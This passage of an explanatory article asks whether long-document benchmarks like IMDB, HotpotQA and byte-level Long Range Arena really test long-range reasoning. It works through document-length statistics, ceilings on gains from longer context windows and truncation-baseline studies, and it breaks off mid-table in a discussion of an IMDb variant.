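# Do long-document benchmarks test long-range reasoning? Document length, shortcuts and the cases of IMDB and HotpotQA

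## What is a long-document benchmark supposed to measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule, used to compare language models. In a long-document benchmark, each task comes with a lot of text, such as a film review to classify as favourable or not, ten encyclopedia paragraphs with a question about them, or a research paper to summarise. Researchers usually treat scores on these tasks as evidence that a model built for long inputs makes good use of the extra text. But if a dataset's answers don't depend on the extra text, a model can score very well without it, and document length alone doesn't show whether they do.

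### Tokens and the 512-token window

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Frequent words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split. *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022) gives the example of "lossless audio", which the WordPiece method splits into "loss", "##less" and "audio". The hash marks show that a piece continues a word. Papers from that period often give document lengths in wordpieces. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once.

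BERT could process at most 512 tokens at once, about a page of print. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on books and Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them. Other researchers could then adapt it to their own tasks with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. BERT beat the previous best results on eleven language tasks, and similar models followed, including RoBERTa, which kept the 512-token limit. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) attributes the limit to memory.

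The memory is needed for self-attention, the central operation of the Transformer, which is the type of network BERT belongs to. In each layer, self-attention compares every token with every token in the input, so an input of n tokens needs n × n comparisons. That is about 262,000 comparisons per layer at 512 tokens and about 16.8 million at 4,096 tokens, so eight times the text needs sixty-four times as many comparisons. According to *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020), this limited inputs to roughly 512 tokens on the hardware and model sizes common in 2020.

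### Three ways round the limit

The simplest remedy is truncation, which keeps the first 512 tokens and discards the rest. This was common practice in document classification. A model that truncates its input is now the natural baseline for any long-window model, and is called a truncation baseline.

Splitting keeps all the text. The model processes the document in chunks of up to 512 tokens, sometimes overlapping, and another component combines the results. Tokens in different chunks can interact only through that last component. Question-answering systems often used a related method, in which a first stage searches for passages that look relevant and a second stage answers from those alone. If the first stage misses a passage, the second cannot recover it.

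Sparse attention changes the model itself by dropping most of the comparisons between tokens. In *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020), each token attends only to a window of w tokens around it, half on each side, so the number of comparisons grows as n × w for an input of n tokens. With w at 512, an input of 4,096 tokens needs about 2.1 million comparisons per layer instead of 16.8 million. Distant tokens can still affect one another, because a token's neighbours in the second layer already carry information from their own neighbours in the first. After ℓ layers, a token can draw on about ℓ × w tokens, half on each side. With twelve layers, that is about 3,070 tokens in either direction, so in an input of the maximum 4,096 tokens the windows alone do not connect the first token with the last. *Longformer* also gives a few chosen tokens global attention, meaning that they attend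 to the whole input and the whole input attends to them. These are a special marker at the start of the text for classification, and the question's tokens for question answering.

BigBird, from Zaheer and colleagues, has the same two components plus a few random connections for each token, and the same 4,096-token maximum. The version they entered on the question-answering leaderboards had the random connections switched off. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they proved that a problem full attention solves in a single layer can require a very large number of sparse layers. A long window therefore lets a model take in a long text, but whether the model relates the text's distant parts has to be tested separately.

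Context windows have since grown from a few hundred tokens to as many as a million (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024, *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*). The 512-token limit matters here because it determined what counted as "long" when researchers chose the first datasets for long-input models.

### IMDB and HotpotQA

IMDB, formally the *Large Movie Review Dataset*, was published by Andrew Maas and five co-authors at Stanford in 2011. It holds 50,000 labelled film reviews, half for training and half for testing, and the task is to classify each one as positive or negative. The labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. According to the release notes, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a rating of 4 out of 10 or lower counts as negative and 7 or higher as positive, and reviews in between are left out. The dataset includes at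 most 30 reviews of any one film, and no film appears in both halves, so a model gains little from memorising names. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, so random guessing scores 50%. Nothing in this design concerns length, and the download even includes word counts for each review, which discard word order.

HotpotQA is a set of 112,779 questions about Wikipedia. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, showed crowd workers two paragraphs at a time and asked for a multi-hop question, meaning one that needed both. One question asks which band a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the album "Apple" was due out had belonged to earlier. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and a paragraph on a different album connects Wood with Malfunkshun, the answer. The procedure aimed for about three-quarters of the questions to work this way,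 with one fact leading to the next. The rest compare two things, for example by asking whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country.

In HotpotQA's distractor setting, a system receives the two paragraphs behind the question (the gold paragraphs) shuffled together with eight distractors. Yang and colleagues picked the distractors from Wikipedia with tf-idf, a search method that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The system must return the answer and the supporting facts, which are the sentences that the crowd worker marked as the basis for the answer. From a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues contested that figure within a year in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019).

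Neither dataset came out of research on long inputs, but there were sensible reasons to borrow them. Beltagy and colleagues wanted a controlled comparison, in which they replaced the attention in a strong BERT-type model with their own and tested it on tasks with established scores. IMDB was a standard classification set, though they noted that most of its reviews are short, with about 13.6% running past 512 wordpieces. Zaheer and colleagues chose document classification because the informative passage might come after the first 512 tokens. HotpotQA's question and ten paragraphs together have a median length of 1,227 tokens and a maximum of 3,560, which is too long for BERT but fits in a 4,096-token window. Beltagy and colleagues hoped that feeding in everything at once could replace the complex systems that short windows had required, although for HotpotQA they kept a first stage that selects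 paragraphs.

From the question-answering results, Zaheer and colleagues concluded that "one can clearly see the importance of using longer context". This is a natural reading of a leaderboard, but it assumes that using distant text improves scores on the datasets, which IMDB's creators never set out to ensure.

Two scoring rules recur. Accuracy, the usual measure for IMDB, is the share of documents that a model labels correctly. F1, the usual measure for HotpotQA, gives partial credit for overlap between the model's answer and the right one:

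F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P, precision, is the share of the words in the model's answer that are also in the right answer, and R, recall, is the share of the right answer's words that the model produced. If the right answer is "Malfunkshun" and the model returns "rock band Malfunkshun", P is 1/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Papers usually report F1 multiplied by 100. HotpotQA also has a joint F1, which multiplies the precision for the answer by the precision for the supporting facts, does the same for recall, and applies the F1 formula to the two products. A system that does poorly on either part therefore gets a low joint F1.

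### Length, use and reasoning

Suppose one model receives all 5,000 tokens of the minutes of a town council meeting and another receives only the first 512. The first page lists the members and their business interests, including Ada Hale's ownership of the ferry. Near the end, the minutes record that a motion to build a bridge failed by one vote, with Hale voting against it.

A model that reads only the start of a long meeting's minutes can answer "Who was present?" The answer to "Did the bridge motion pass?" is near the end, so only a model with a long window can get it other than by luck. This is long-range use, meaning that text beyond a short window improves the answer. But a 512-token window over the right page would have worked equally well. "Did anyone with money at stake vote on the bridge?" requires long-range reasoning, because the answer depends on both the list of interests and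 the record of the vote, and no single short window contains both. All three questions have the same input length, so a benchmark made up of questions like the first could be labelled "long-document" without testing long-range use or reasoning.

Goldman and colleagues similarly object that the field groups very different tasks together because their inputs are equally long. They propose two measures instead. Scope is the minimum amount of information that a task needs. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find, and it rises when the information is obscurely worded, when irrelevant text separates its parts, or when the document gives it only once. They give examples based on the Wikipedia article on New York City. Asking for the population has small scope and low dispersion. Asking whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy has higher dispersion because it needs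 snippets from at least two places. Counting the syllables in the article has the largest possible scope and low dispersion. Asking what makes the city prominent in the world is high on both measures.

Scope and dispersion are deliberately informal measures, and Goldman and colleagues call their own placement of existing benchmarks subjective. The measures also match long-range reasoning imperfectly. Large scope does not by itself require a long window, because a model can split an article into chunks, count the syllables in each and add up the counts. High dispersion does not require one either, since two snippets separated by a paragraph of irrelevant text may still fit within 512 tokens. HotpotQA has small scope, at most two short paragraphs, and any difficulty it has comes from dispersion. IMDB is harder to place because one blunt sentence may be enough to classify some reviews, while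 others may need to be weighed as a whole, and the star ratings don't distinguish the two kinds.

### Three conditions

If a model with a long context window outscores one with a short window, the difference is evidence of long-range reasoning only if enough of the documents are longer than the short window, the text needed to answer lies outside that window, and the model can't get the answer without that text.

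The first condition concerns the distribution of document lengths in a dataset. The most useful summary here is the excess fraction, the share of documents longer than the short model's window. When a document fits in that window, both models receive the same text, so the longer window adds nothing. Zaheer and colleagues computed this fraction for a 512-token window on their classification datasets and got 0.14 for IMDB, 0.04 for a set of Yelp reviews and 1.00 for a set of research papers.

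The second condition is separate because a long document can still have its answer on the first page. A truncation baseline checks for this directly. If a model that reads only the opening does about as well as one that reads everything, either the rest of the text was not needed or the long model did not use it. A test of long-range reasoning also requires the necessary pieces to be too far apart to fit in any one window. HotpotQA does not guarantee this. At the median length, 512 tokens cover about four of the ten paragraphs. If the paragraphs are of equal length and the shuffle is random, the two gold paragraphs fall within four consecutive places in 24 of the 45 possible pairs of positions, a little over half. This rough estimate suggests that a short window in the right spot could often hold everything needed to answer the question.

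The third condition is the hardest to meet. A shortcut is a way to the right answer that skips the reasoning the test was built to require. If the clerk had written "Ada Hale, owner of the ferry, voted against" on the last page, a model could answer the question about money at stake by looking up that one sentence. Other shortcuts come from outside the document. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on the text of English Wikipedia, which is also the source of HotpotQA's paragraphs, so a model may associate Andrew Wood with Malfunkshun before it receives any paragraph. To test for this, researchers can measure the closed-book score, which is the model's score when it gets the question and no document.

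Two further comparisons help show what makes a task difficult. A retrieval baseline searches for a few passages and answers from those. If it matches the long-window model, the task needed good searching more than a long window. The gold-evidence score is what a model achieves when it receives only the passages marked as necessary. In the original HotpotQA paper, Yang and colleagues' baseline model scored an F1 of 58.3 with all ten paragraphs and 63.6 with only the two gold ones. Removing every distractor raised the score by about five points, so most of the model's errors had some other cause.

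## How much can a long-context model gain when most documents are short?

Length is the easiest of the three conditions to check, because it takes only a token count and the short model's score. Together they give an upper limit on how much a longer window can add. On IMDB, that limit is probably about one percentage point or less.

### The ceiling

Suppose two models differ only in their context windows, and researchers test both on the same documents. Let p be the excess fraction. Let e be the share of the long documents, meaning those that overflow the short window, that the short model gets wrong, and f the share of them that the long model gets wrong. The models give the same answers on every other document, so the difference in overall accuracy comes entirely from the long ones:

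gain = p × (e − f)

Since f can't be less than zero,

gain ≤ p × e

If 100 of 1,000 documents are long and the short-context model gets 20 of those 100 wrong, getting all 100 right with a long-context model adds 2 percentage points to overall accuracy.

Beltagy and colleagues report RoBERTa's accuracy only for IMDB as a whole, so the simplest way to estimate the possible gain is to assume that long reviews are as hard as the rest. RoBERTa scored 95.3%, an error rate of 4.7%, and 13.6% of reviews exceed 512 wordpieces. Under that assumption, the most a long-context model could gain on the long reviews is 0.136 × 4.7, or about 0.64 points. Longformer scored 95.7%, a gain of 0.4 points.

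Longformer's 0.4-point gain may be nearly two-thirds of the most a long window could add on IMDB, so its small size is weak evidence that the window hardly helps. IMDB is a poor test of long windows, since a useless one and a perfect one would score within 0.64 points of each other.

Assuming that long and short reviews are equally hard slightly understates the short model's error on the long ones. In *Attention over pre-trained Sentence Embeddings for Long Document Classification*, Abdaoui and Dutta (2023) trained RoBERTa on the first 512 tokens of each review. It classified 95.6% of short reviews and 93.0% of long ones correctly. Long reviews were 14.1% of the test set, so the 7.0% error rate on them raises the ceiling on a long-context model's gain to about 0.99 points. In the extreme case where all of RoBERTa's errors fell on long reviews, the ceiling would be 4.7 points.

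The other assumption, that the models differ only in their window, never quite holds. Longformer starts from RoBERTa's weights and then trains for another 65,000 steps on long documents. Its sparse attention also processes even a 400-token review differently. The ceiling doesn't include improvements on short reviews, so a gain above it would suggest that something other than the window had helped.

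The gain also depends on how the short model handles long reviews. Beltagy and colleagues say their RoBERTa baseline split long reviews instead of truncating them, so their 0.4 points estimate the benefit of reading a review in one pass rather than in pieces. The ceiling applies either way, because a review that fits the short model's window is neither split nor truncated.

### Is 0.4 points more than noise?

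A different sample of test reviews would give a slightly different score. The standard error of an accuracy a on n reviews is the square root of a(1 − a)/n, or about 0.13 points for an accuracy of 0.953 on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews. A gain of 0.4 points, or 100 reviews, is three times that. The standard error of the difference between two scores is larger, about 0.19 points if the models' errors are unrelated. But both models are tested on the same reviews and probably fail on many of the same ones, which lowers that figure. With 25,000 reviews, the gain is therefore probably real.

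Longformer's score may not be based on 25,000 reviews. Beltagy and colleagues label their results as development-set scores, and IMDB comes with only a training half and a test half. If they held out a tenth of the training half, 2,500 reviews, the standard error would be 0.42 points, as large as the gain.

Training also adds noise, because two runs of the same model with different random starting points give different scores. Zaheer and colleagues ran each model five times on IMDB. RoBERTa, truncating at 512 tokens, averaged 95.0% and BigBird averaged 95.2%, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. They acknowledged that the gains they saw on longer datasets did not appear here. The best published score they list for IMDB is 97.4%, which is 2.4 points above their RoBERTa. That gain is more than twice the higher ceiling, so most of it must have come from something other than a longer window.

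### How long the reviews are

*HiPool* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2023) counted the tokens in all 50,000 IMDB reviews. The median is 225, the mean 301 and the maximum 3,152, so the typical review fills less than half of a 512-token window. The test reviews that exceed the window have a median length of 693 tokens, and a model that truncates a review of that length still receives about three-quarters of it. By the same counts, only about 12% of the text in the test half comes after the 512th token of its review.

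These figures depend on how length is counted, because tokenizers split the same review into different numbers of pieces, and a word count would be lower than a token count. Beltagy and colleagues give a mean of 300 wordpieces and find that 95% of reviews have 705 or fewer. Li and colleagues put this 95th percentile at 771. With RoBERTa's tokenizer, Abdaoui and Dutta found means of 323 for the training half and 314 for the test half. The share of long reviews stays close to 14% despite these differences.

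One published count seems to contradict that share. Abdaoui and Dutta list 7,729 of the 25,000 training reviews (31%) as longer than 512 tokens, compared with 3,537 test reviews (14%). A share of 31% would more than double the equal-difficulty ceiling, to about 1.5 points.

The 31% figure for the training half is probably a mistake. Li and colleagues counted 3,250 long reviews in the training half and 3,490 in the test half, 13.5% of the total, which fits both the 13.6% from Beltagy and colleagues and the 0.14 from Zaheer and colleagues. The near-equal mean lengths of the two halves are also evidence against it. Long training reviews average 761 tokens by Li and colleagues' count. If 31% of the training half were that long, the remaining reviews would have to average about 127 tokens to give a mean of 323, while the short reviews in the test half average about 240. It is hard to see why the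 two halves would differ so much. In any case, the ceiling depends only on the reviews used for scoring, and the two counts nearly agree for the test half.

### Longer datasets did not reliably give larger gains

Beltagy and colleagues compared Longformer with RoBERTa on six datasets, including IMDB. Hyperpartisan is a set of news articles to be classified as extremely partisan or not. WikiHop is a multiple-choice test with up to 79 candidate answers and 63 supporting paragraphs per question. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with Wikipedia articles that may or may not contain the answer. The table lists Longformer's gains on five of the datasets and the median length of each. The lengths come from Li and colleagues for the two classification sets and from Zaheer and colleagues for the three question-answering sets.

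| Dataset | Score | Median length (tokens) | RoBERTa | Longformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | accuracy | 225 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 0.4 |
| Hyperpartisan | F1 | 547 | 87.4 | 94.8 | 7.4 |
| HotpotQA | joint F1 | 1,227 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 0.9 |
| WikiHop | accuracy | 1,541 | 72.4 | 75.0 | 2.6 |
| TriviaQA | F1 | 4,900 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 0.9 |

The sixth dataset, OntoNotes, asks a model to group the mentions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Longformer gained 0.2 points there, from 78.4 to 78.6. Beltagy and colleagues found that mentions of the same thing usually lie close together, so a model that processes the text in separate chunks could still link them.

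TriviaQA has by far the longest inputs but one of the smaller gains, even though it had room for a larger one. At least half the questions in each of the three question-answering sets have inputs longer than 512 tokens. If long inputs are as hard as short ones and missing F1 points count as errors, the ceiling on the gain is therefore at least 12.9 points for TriviaQA, 13.8 for WikiHop and 18.3 for HotpotQA. Longformer's gains were far smaller. Beltagy and colleagues suggest that on TriviaQA the text near the answer is often enough, and that HotpotQA's labelled supporting facts teach models to find the right passages and then rely on local context. WikiHop has no such labels, and Longformer lost accuracy on it when they cut the input to 512 tokens.

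Hyperpartisan has the largest gain and the weakest evidence. Beltagy and colleagues tested on a tenth of its 645 articles. With about 65 test articles, each is worth about 1.5 points, so the gain of 7.4 points comes to about five articles. The standard error of RoBERTa's score of 87.4 is about 4 points. They averaged five training runs, which reduces the variation from training but does little about the variation from which articles were in the test set. Li and colleagues also warn that models easily overfit a dataset of this size. The gain exceeds the equal-difficulty ceiling of 6.7 points (an excess fraction of 0.53 times the 12.6 points RoBERTa was missing), but only by about half an article.

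Zaheer and colleagues report the excess fraction for each of their classification sets, so the ceiling can be compared with BigBird's gains. Their Arxiv set contains research papers to be sorted into 11 classes, and Patents has 663 classes. The last column is again based on the assumption that long documents are as hard as short ones.

| Dataset | Excess fraction | RoBERTa | BigBird | Gain | Ceiling |
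|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.04 | 71.75 | 72.16 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| IMDB | 0.14 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hyperpartisan | 0.53 | 87.8 | 92.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Patents | 0.90 | 67.07 | 69.30 | 2.2 | 29.6 |
| Arxiv | 1.00 | 87.42 | 92.31 | 4.9 | 12.6 |

A large gain was possible on Patents, unlike on the two review datasets, but BigBird gained only 2.2 points there. Zaheer and colleagues observe that BigBird helps more when documents are longer and there are fewer training examples. Arxiv has about 30,000 training examples, while Patents has 1.9 million. With that much data, a model may learn to do nearly as well from the opening of a patent as from all of it.

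At the smaller of the two model sizes, the better version of BigBird beat Longformer by 3.4 points on HotpotQA, 4.3 on TriviaQA and 0.9 on WikiHop. Both models take 4,096 tokens, so window length doesn't explain these gaps. Beltagy and colleagues point out that BigBird's pretraining used sixteen times as much computation as Longformer's. On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, BigBird's lead over Longformer is about four times as large as Longformer's gain over RoBERTa, so a small advantage for a long-window model over a short-window one could easily come from its training.

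On the public leaderboards, the larger BigBird model scored 84.5 on TriviaQA against Longformer's 77.3, and 82.3 on WikiHop against Longformer's 81.9. On HotpotQA, BigBird scored 73.6 and Longformer 73.2, both below the 74.2 of a system built around a graph network.

### Making IMDB longer by counting bytes

One response to short documents was to split the same text into smaller units. In *Long Range Arena*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) assembled six tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements to compare Transformers designed for long inputs. One task is IMDB, which the models read byte by byte (letter by letter, for English text) "in order to simulate a longer input sequence". Every input is fixed at about 4,000 bytes, with longer reviews cut and shorter ones padded.

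The sentence "The plot drags, but the ending saves it." has 10 tokens, if each word and punctuation mark counts as one, and 40 bytes. The word "saves" comes five tokens after "drags", or 22 bytes after it, but someone who needed both words would have to read the same text either way. At four bytes a token, 4,000 bytes hold only about 1,000 tokens, a quarter of what Longformer can take in. Byte-level IMDB therefore has long inputs as far as memory and speed are concerned, but the evidence for a review's sentiment is no more spread out than in ordinary IMDB.

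Reading bytes made the task much harder. Tay and colleagues trained every model from scratch. An ordinary Transformer scored 64.3%, Longformer 62.9%, BigBird 64.0% and the best of the eleven models 65.9%, while guessing gives 50%. They note that models trained from scratch score in the high 80s on the word-level version of IMDB. So most of the difficulty seems to come from having to learn what words are from their letters.

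Tay and colleagues tried to check that the tasks needed distant information. For each task, they took their best ordinary Transformer and measured the average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to, weighted by attention strength. The distances were large on every task, and they concluded that a model had to do more than combine local information. But this measure describes only one trained model per task, and the one for IMDB got more than a third of the reviews wrong. Tay and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a better model might need to attend only to shorter ranges.

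In *Classification of Long Sequential Data Using Circular Dilated Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheng, Khalitov and colleagues (2022) tested a plain convolutional network, in which each layer combines a position only with its immediate neighbours. It scored 87.3% on byte-level IMDB, compared with 68.4% for the best Transformer variant in their comparison. Their own network, designed to let information travel across the whole input, scored 87.6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the plain one. They suggested that the two text tasks in the suite rely mainly on local patterns.

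Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, tested that suggestion by restricting how far a network could reach. Their network had four layers, each reaching three bytes to either side, so each position could draw only on a window of 25 bytes, about five words. It scored 90.6% on byte-level IMDB, compared with 90.4% for MEGA, the strongest model on the benchmark at the time. Cutting the reach to two bytes per layer still gave 89.0%, and widening it to 30 bytes lowered the score to 85.4%.

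The network still processes the whole review, so cues from any part of it can affect the prediction. It cannot interpret one passage in the light of another a paragraph away, and that ability added nothing measurable on this task. Byte-level IMDB may involve long-range use, but these results provide no evidence that it needs long-range reasoning.

The original Transformer scores were also weak evidence about long-range ability. Miralles-González and colleagues raised an ordinary Transformer's score on the same task from 64.3% to 90.3% without changing its access to distant text. They encoded positions differently and added a training objective in which the model had to fill in hidden bytes. Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, found that building a preference for nearby tokens into attention improved results on Long Range Arena,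 even though the benchmark is meant to test long-range ability.

The criticism is weaker for some of the other tasks. In Pathfinder, a model receives an image as a row of pixels and must decide whether a dashed line connects two points. The networks restricted to two or three positions per layer scored about 52%, close to guessing, and even those with a reach of 30 scored 72%, against MEGA's 96%. Miralles-González and colleagues recommend synthetic tasks of this kind because the designer controls how far apart the evidence lies. They doubt that natural language suits a test of long-range ability that takes little compute. Byte-level IMDB is still used as a long-sequence task, for example in *LapMerge* (2026), a paper on merging tokens to save computation.

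### The same problem at 128,000 tokens

Context windows are now longer than the documents in most of the datasets that replaced IMDB. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that most natural-language datasets in existing benchmarks are too short to test the leading models, whose windows usually hold 128,000 tokens or more. Its examples are four datasets from ZeroSCROLLS, an earlier long-document benchmark. The median document has about 6,000 tokens in QASPER, 8,000 in SQuALITY, 9,000 in QuALITY and 12,000 in GovReport. The longest document in any of the four has about 33,000 tokens.

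These would have been very long documents in 2020. But when a model with a 64,000-token window is compared with one with a 128,000-token window, the excess fraction is zero on all four datasets, and so is the ceiling. Any difference between the two models' scores has to come from something other than the longer window.

Yen and colleagues built HELMET partly from longer material, including novels and legal documents, and cut documents from the end to reach a chosen length. Median document length ranges from about 73,000 tokens for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, to 191,000 for a set of questions about novels. Even with these longer documents, the largest possible gain depends on which context windows are compared. A model with a 128,000-token window can fit more than half of NarrativeQA's documents whole. If questions about short and long documents are equally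 hard, a million-token window could therefore correct fewer than half of that model's errors.

For question answering over Wikipedia, HELMET adds passages until the input reaches the required length. It shuffles HotpotQA's two gold paragraphs among as many distractors as that length allows. Unlike counting bytes, adding passages moves the gold paragraphs farther apart, but the answer still depends on the same two short paragraphs however long the input becomes.

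Some newer benchmarks have longer inputs. *LooGLE v2* (2025) has inputs from 16,000 to 2 million tokens, so the longest far exceed a 128,000-token window. One of its stated limitations is that average length differs considerably between tasks. A lower score on longer inputs may therefore mean only that the tasks with long inputs are harder. Comparing scores by length on IMDB has the same problem, since it assumes that short and long inputs are equally difficult.

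A better model tends to score higher at every length, so *100-LongBench* (2025) reports a model's scores on inputs of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, as its base ability, alongside its average on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000. If one model leads another by five points on both the short and the long inputs, its lead on the long ones is no evidence that it handles length better.

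## Does reading the rest of a long document improve the answer?

Long documents give a long-window model more text to use, but that text may not improve its answers at all. A European Union regulation opens with a title that names its subject, so a model may need little else to label the subject. BigBird gained only a little on patents, although nine in ten overflow a 512-token window, which suggests that the opening of a patent may also be nearly enough. A truncation baseline, which gives the model only the start of each document, tests this directly.

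### The truncation baseline

Park, Vyas and Shah (2022), in *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, ran this check because many earlier papers had not. Some proposals for long-document classifiers had no truncation baseline at all, and others had nothing else to compare with. They tested six models:

- BERT on the first 512 tokens.
- BERT+TextRank, which adds up to 512 more tokens from the sentences that TextRank, a sentence-ranking algorithm, scores highest.
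- BERT+Random, which adds up to 512 tokens of randomly chosen sentences instead.
- Longformer, which takes in up to 4,096 tokens.
- ToBERT, which runs BERT on 200-token chunks of the whole document and combines the results with another Transformer layer.
- CogLTX, which trains two BERT-type models together to pick out a few key sentences and classify from those.

Park and colleagues used four existing datasets. Hyperpartisan is the small set of news articles on which Longformer had its largest gain. 20NewsGroups has online posts on 20 topics, EURLEX has EU legal acts with 4,271 possible subject labels, and Book Summary has Wikipedia summaries of books with 227 possible genres. They also made altered versions of EURLEX and Book Summary. The table gives average scores over five runs, as accuracy for Hyperpartisan and 20NewsGroups and as micro-F1 for the rest. Micro-F1 is F1 computed from the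 pooled right and wrong labels of all classes.

| | Hyperpartisan | 20NewsGroups | EURLEX | Inverted EURLEX | Book Summary | Paired Book Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents over 512 tokens (%) | 53.5 | 14.7 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 38.8 | 75.5 |
| BERT | 92.0 | 84.8 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 58.2 | 52.2 |
| BERT+TextRank | 91.2 | 85.0 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| BERT+Random | 89.2 | 84.7 | 73.2 | 71.5 | 59.4 | 56.6 |
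| Longformer | 95.7 | 83.4 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| ToBERT | 89.5 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 58.2 | 57.1 |
| CogLTX | 94.8 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 58.3 | 55.9 |

Plain BERT was compared with Longformer, ToBERT and CogLTX in six settings each, and it scored higher in 10 of the 18 comparisons. One of BERT's eight losses is doubtful, because ToBERT ran out of memory on 20NewsGroups and the table repeats the score from the original ToBERT paper. Longformer's lead over BERT on Hyperpartisan is two or three articles out of 65.

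Short documents could have hidden a benefit on long ones, so Park and colleagues also scored the test documents longer than 512 tokens separately. BERT still did better in 9 of the 17 comparisons they could make. On the long EURLEX documents it scored 66.8, compared with 62.0 for the best of the three specialised models.

Longformer's EURLEX scores probably reflect poor training. It received all the text that BERT received and more, so missing information can't explain why it scored 18.6 points lower. Park and colleagues report that Longformer did badly on most datasets at the usual learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. They therefore used a rate of 0.005, at least a hundred times higher. A better-tuned Longformer might have beaten BERT on some of these datasets.

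The two extended BERT models are a cleaner test because they differ from the baseline only in the extra text. On the four unaltered datasets, the extra text raised the score by at most 1.2 points and often lowered it. However, the random sentences could repeat ones from the first 512 tokens, so in a 700-token document much of the "extra" text may not have been new.

Longformer took about 12 times as long as BERT to train and to run on Hyperpartisan, whose articles average 744 tokens. CogLTX took 105 times as long to train. Newer models process long inputs much faster. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) reports speeds for ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model with an 8,192-token window. ModernBERT processed about 76,000 tokens a second on 512-token inputs and 74,000 on 4,096-token inputs, while BERT processed 98,000 on 512-token inputs. At those speeds, ModernBERT would take about twice as long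 to process a 744-token article as BERT takes to process 512 tokens, and about 11 times as long to process a 4,096-token document, mainly because the document has eight times as much text.

### Moving the deciding text

EURLEX documents start with a header and recitals, the paragraphs that give the reasons for the act. Park and colleagues report that earlier work got almost the same performance from these two parts alone as from the full text. They therefore reversed the order of the sections to make Inverted EURLEX, in which the most useful text comes last.

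BERT's score fell by only 2.6 points on the inverted set, from 73.1 to 70.5, and by 3.9 points on long documents. About half of the documents fit in 512 tokens, so BERT could still read all of their text after the reversal. The body of an act presumably also contains many clues to its subject. BERT+Random did best on the inverted set, but only by 0.9 points over BERT. Longformer and ToBERT, which read long continuous stretches, did worse than the models that select sentences. Park and colleagues suggest that models do better to ignore some of the text in these documents.

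Paired Book Summary joins two book summaries into one document, averaging 1,149 tokens. A model has to pick up genre cues from both books, and the second summary often begins after BERT's window ends. This is the only one of the six settings in which every other model beat BERT. Longformer scored 57.8, compared with 52.2 for BERT.

BERT with randomly chosen sentences scored 56.6, achieving nearly four-fifths of Longformer's gain. It takes in up to 1,024 tokens, which is most of an average pair. The paired set therefore tests whether a model can use text from across a long input, but not long-range reasoning, because a model could label each summary separately and merge the two lists of genres.

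### Where truncation costs a lot

Dai, Chalkidis and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, used longer documents and found a much larger effect. Their main dataset, MIMIC-III, consists of discharge summaries from intensive care units. The model must assign each summary its diagnosis and procedure codes, typically about six, from the 50 most frequent. ECtHR contains cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and the model must predict which articles of the human rights convention a state allegedly violated. Test documents average 2,737 tokens in MIMIC-III and 2,532 in ECtHR.

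One study compared long-document models with three baselines that take in only 512 tokens: the first 512, a random 512, and the 512 ranked most informative by tf-idf.

| Input | MIMIC-III (micro-F1) | ECtHR (micro-F1) | 20NewsGroups (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 56.1 | 73.5 | 86.1 |
| Random 512 tokens | 51.1 | 79.0 | 85.3 |
| Most informative 512 tokens | 55.2 | 72.4 | 86.2 |
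| Longformer, 4,096 tokens | 68.2 | 81.0 | 86.3 |

On MIMIC-III, Longformer beat truncation by 12.1 points. A small part of this gain came from an extra component that lets each code draw on different parts of the text. The component added 1.1 points on the development set. Most of the rest must come from text that the baselines never received, and no way of choosing 512 tokens came close to Longformer's score. Those 512 tokens cover less than a fifth of an average summary, and a patient with six codes may have evidence for them in six places.

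On ECtHR, Longformer gained 7.5 points over using the first 512 tokens but only 2.0 over using a random 512. Case documents seem to open with relatively uninformative text, so the usual comparison with the opening alone makes the long window look much more useful than a comparison with a random sample does.

Dai and colleagues point out that the documents in the study by Park and colleagues average about 700 tokens. They advise considering a long-document model when documents average about 2,000 tokens. Both studies found that a longer window made almost no difference on 20NewsGroups.

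One result that seems to contradict the previous findings on IMDB comes from a different dataset with the same name. In *Exploiting Rich Textual User-Product Context for Improving Sentiment Analysis*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2022) used 84,919 IMDb reviews that identify the reviewer and the film. This dataset has ten classes, while the standard one has two. Its reviews average 395 words, and 30.8% exceed 512 tokens, more than twice the share in the standard set. Most of the paper is about using the reviewer and film identities to improve predictions, but in one experiment they removed the identities and trained Longformer on the review text alone with different length limits.

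| Maximum length (tokens) | Reviews cut short (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96.3 | 33.9 |
| 256 | 68.7 | 37.2 |
| 384 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
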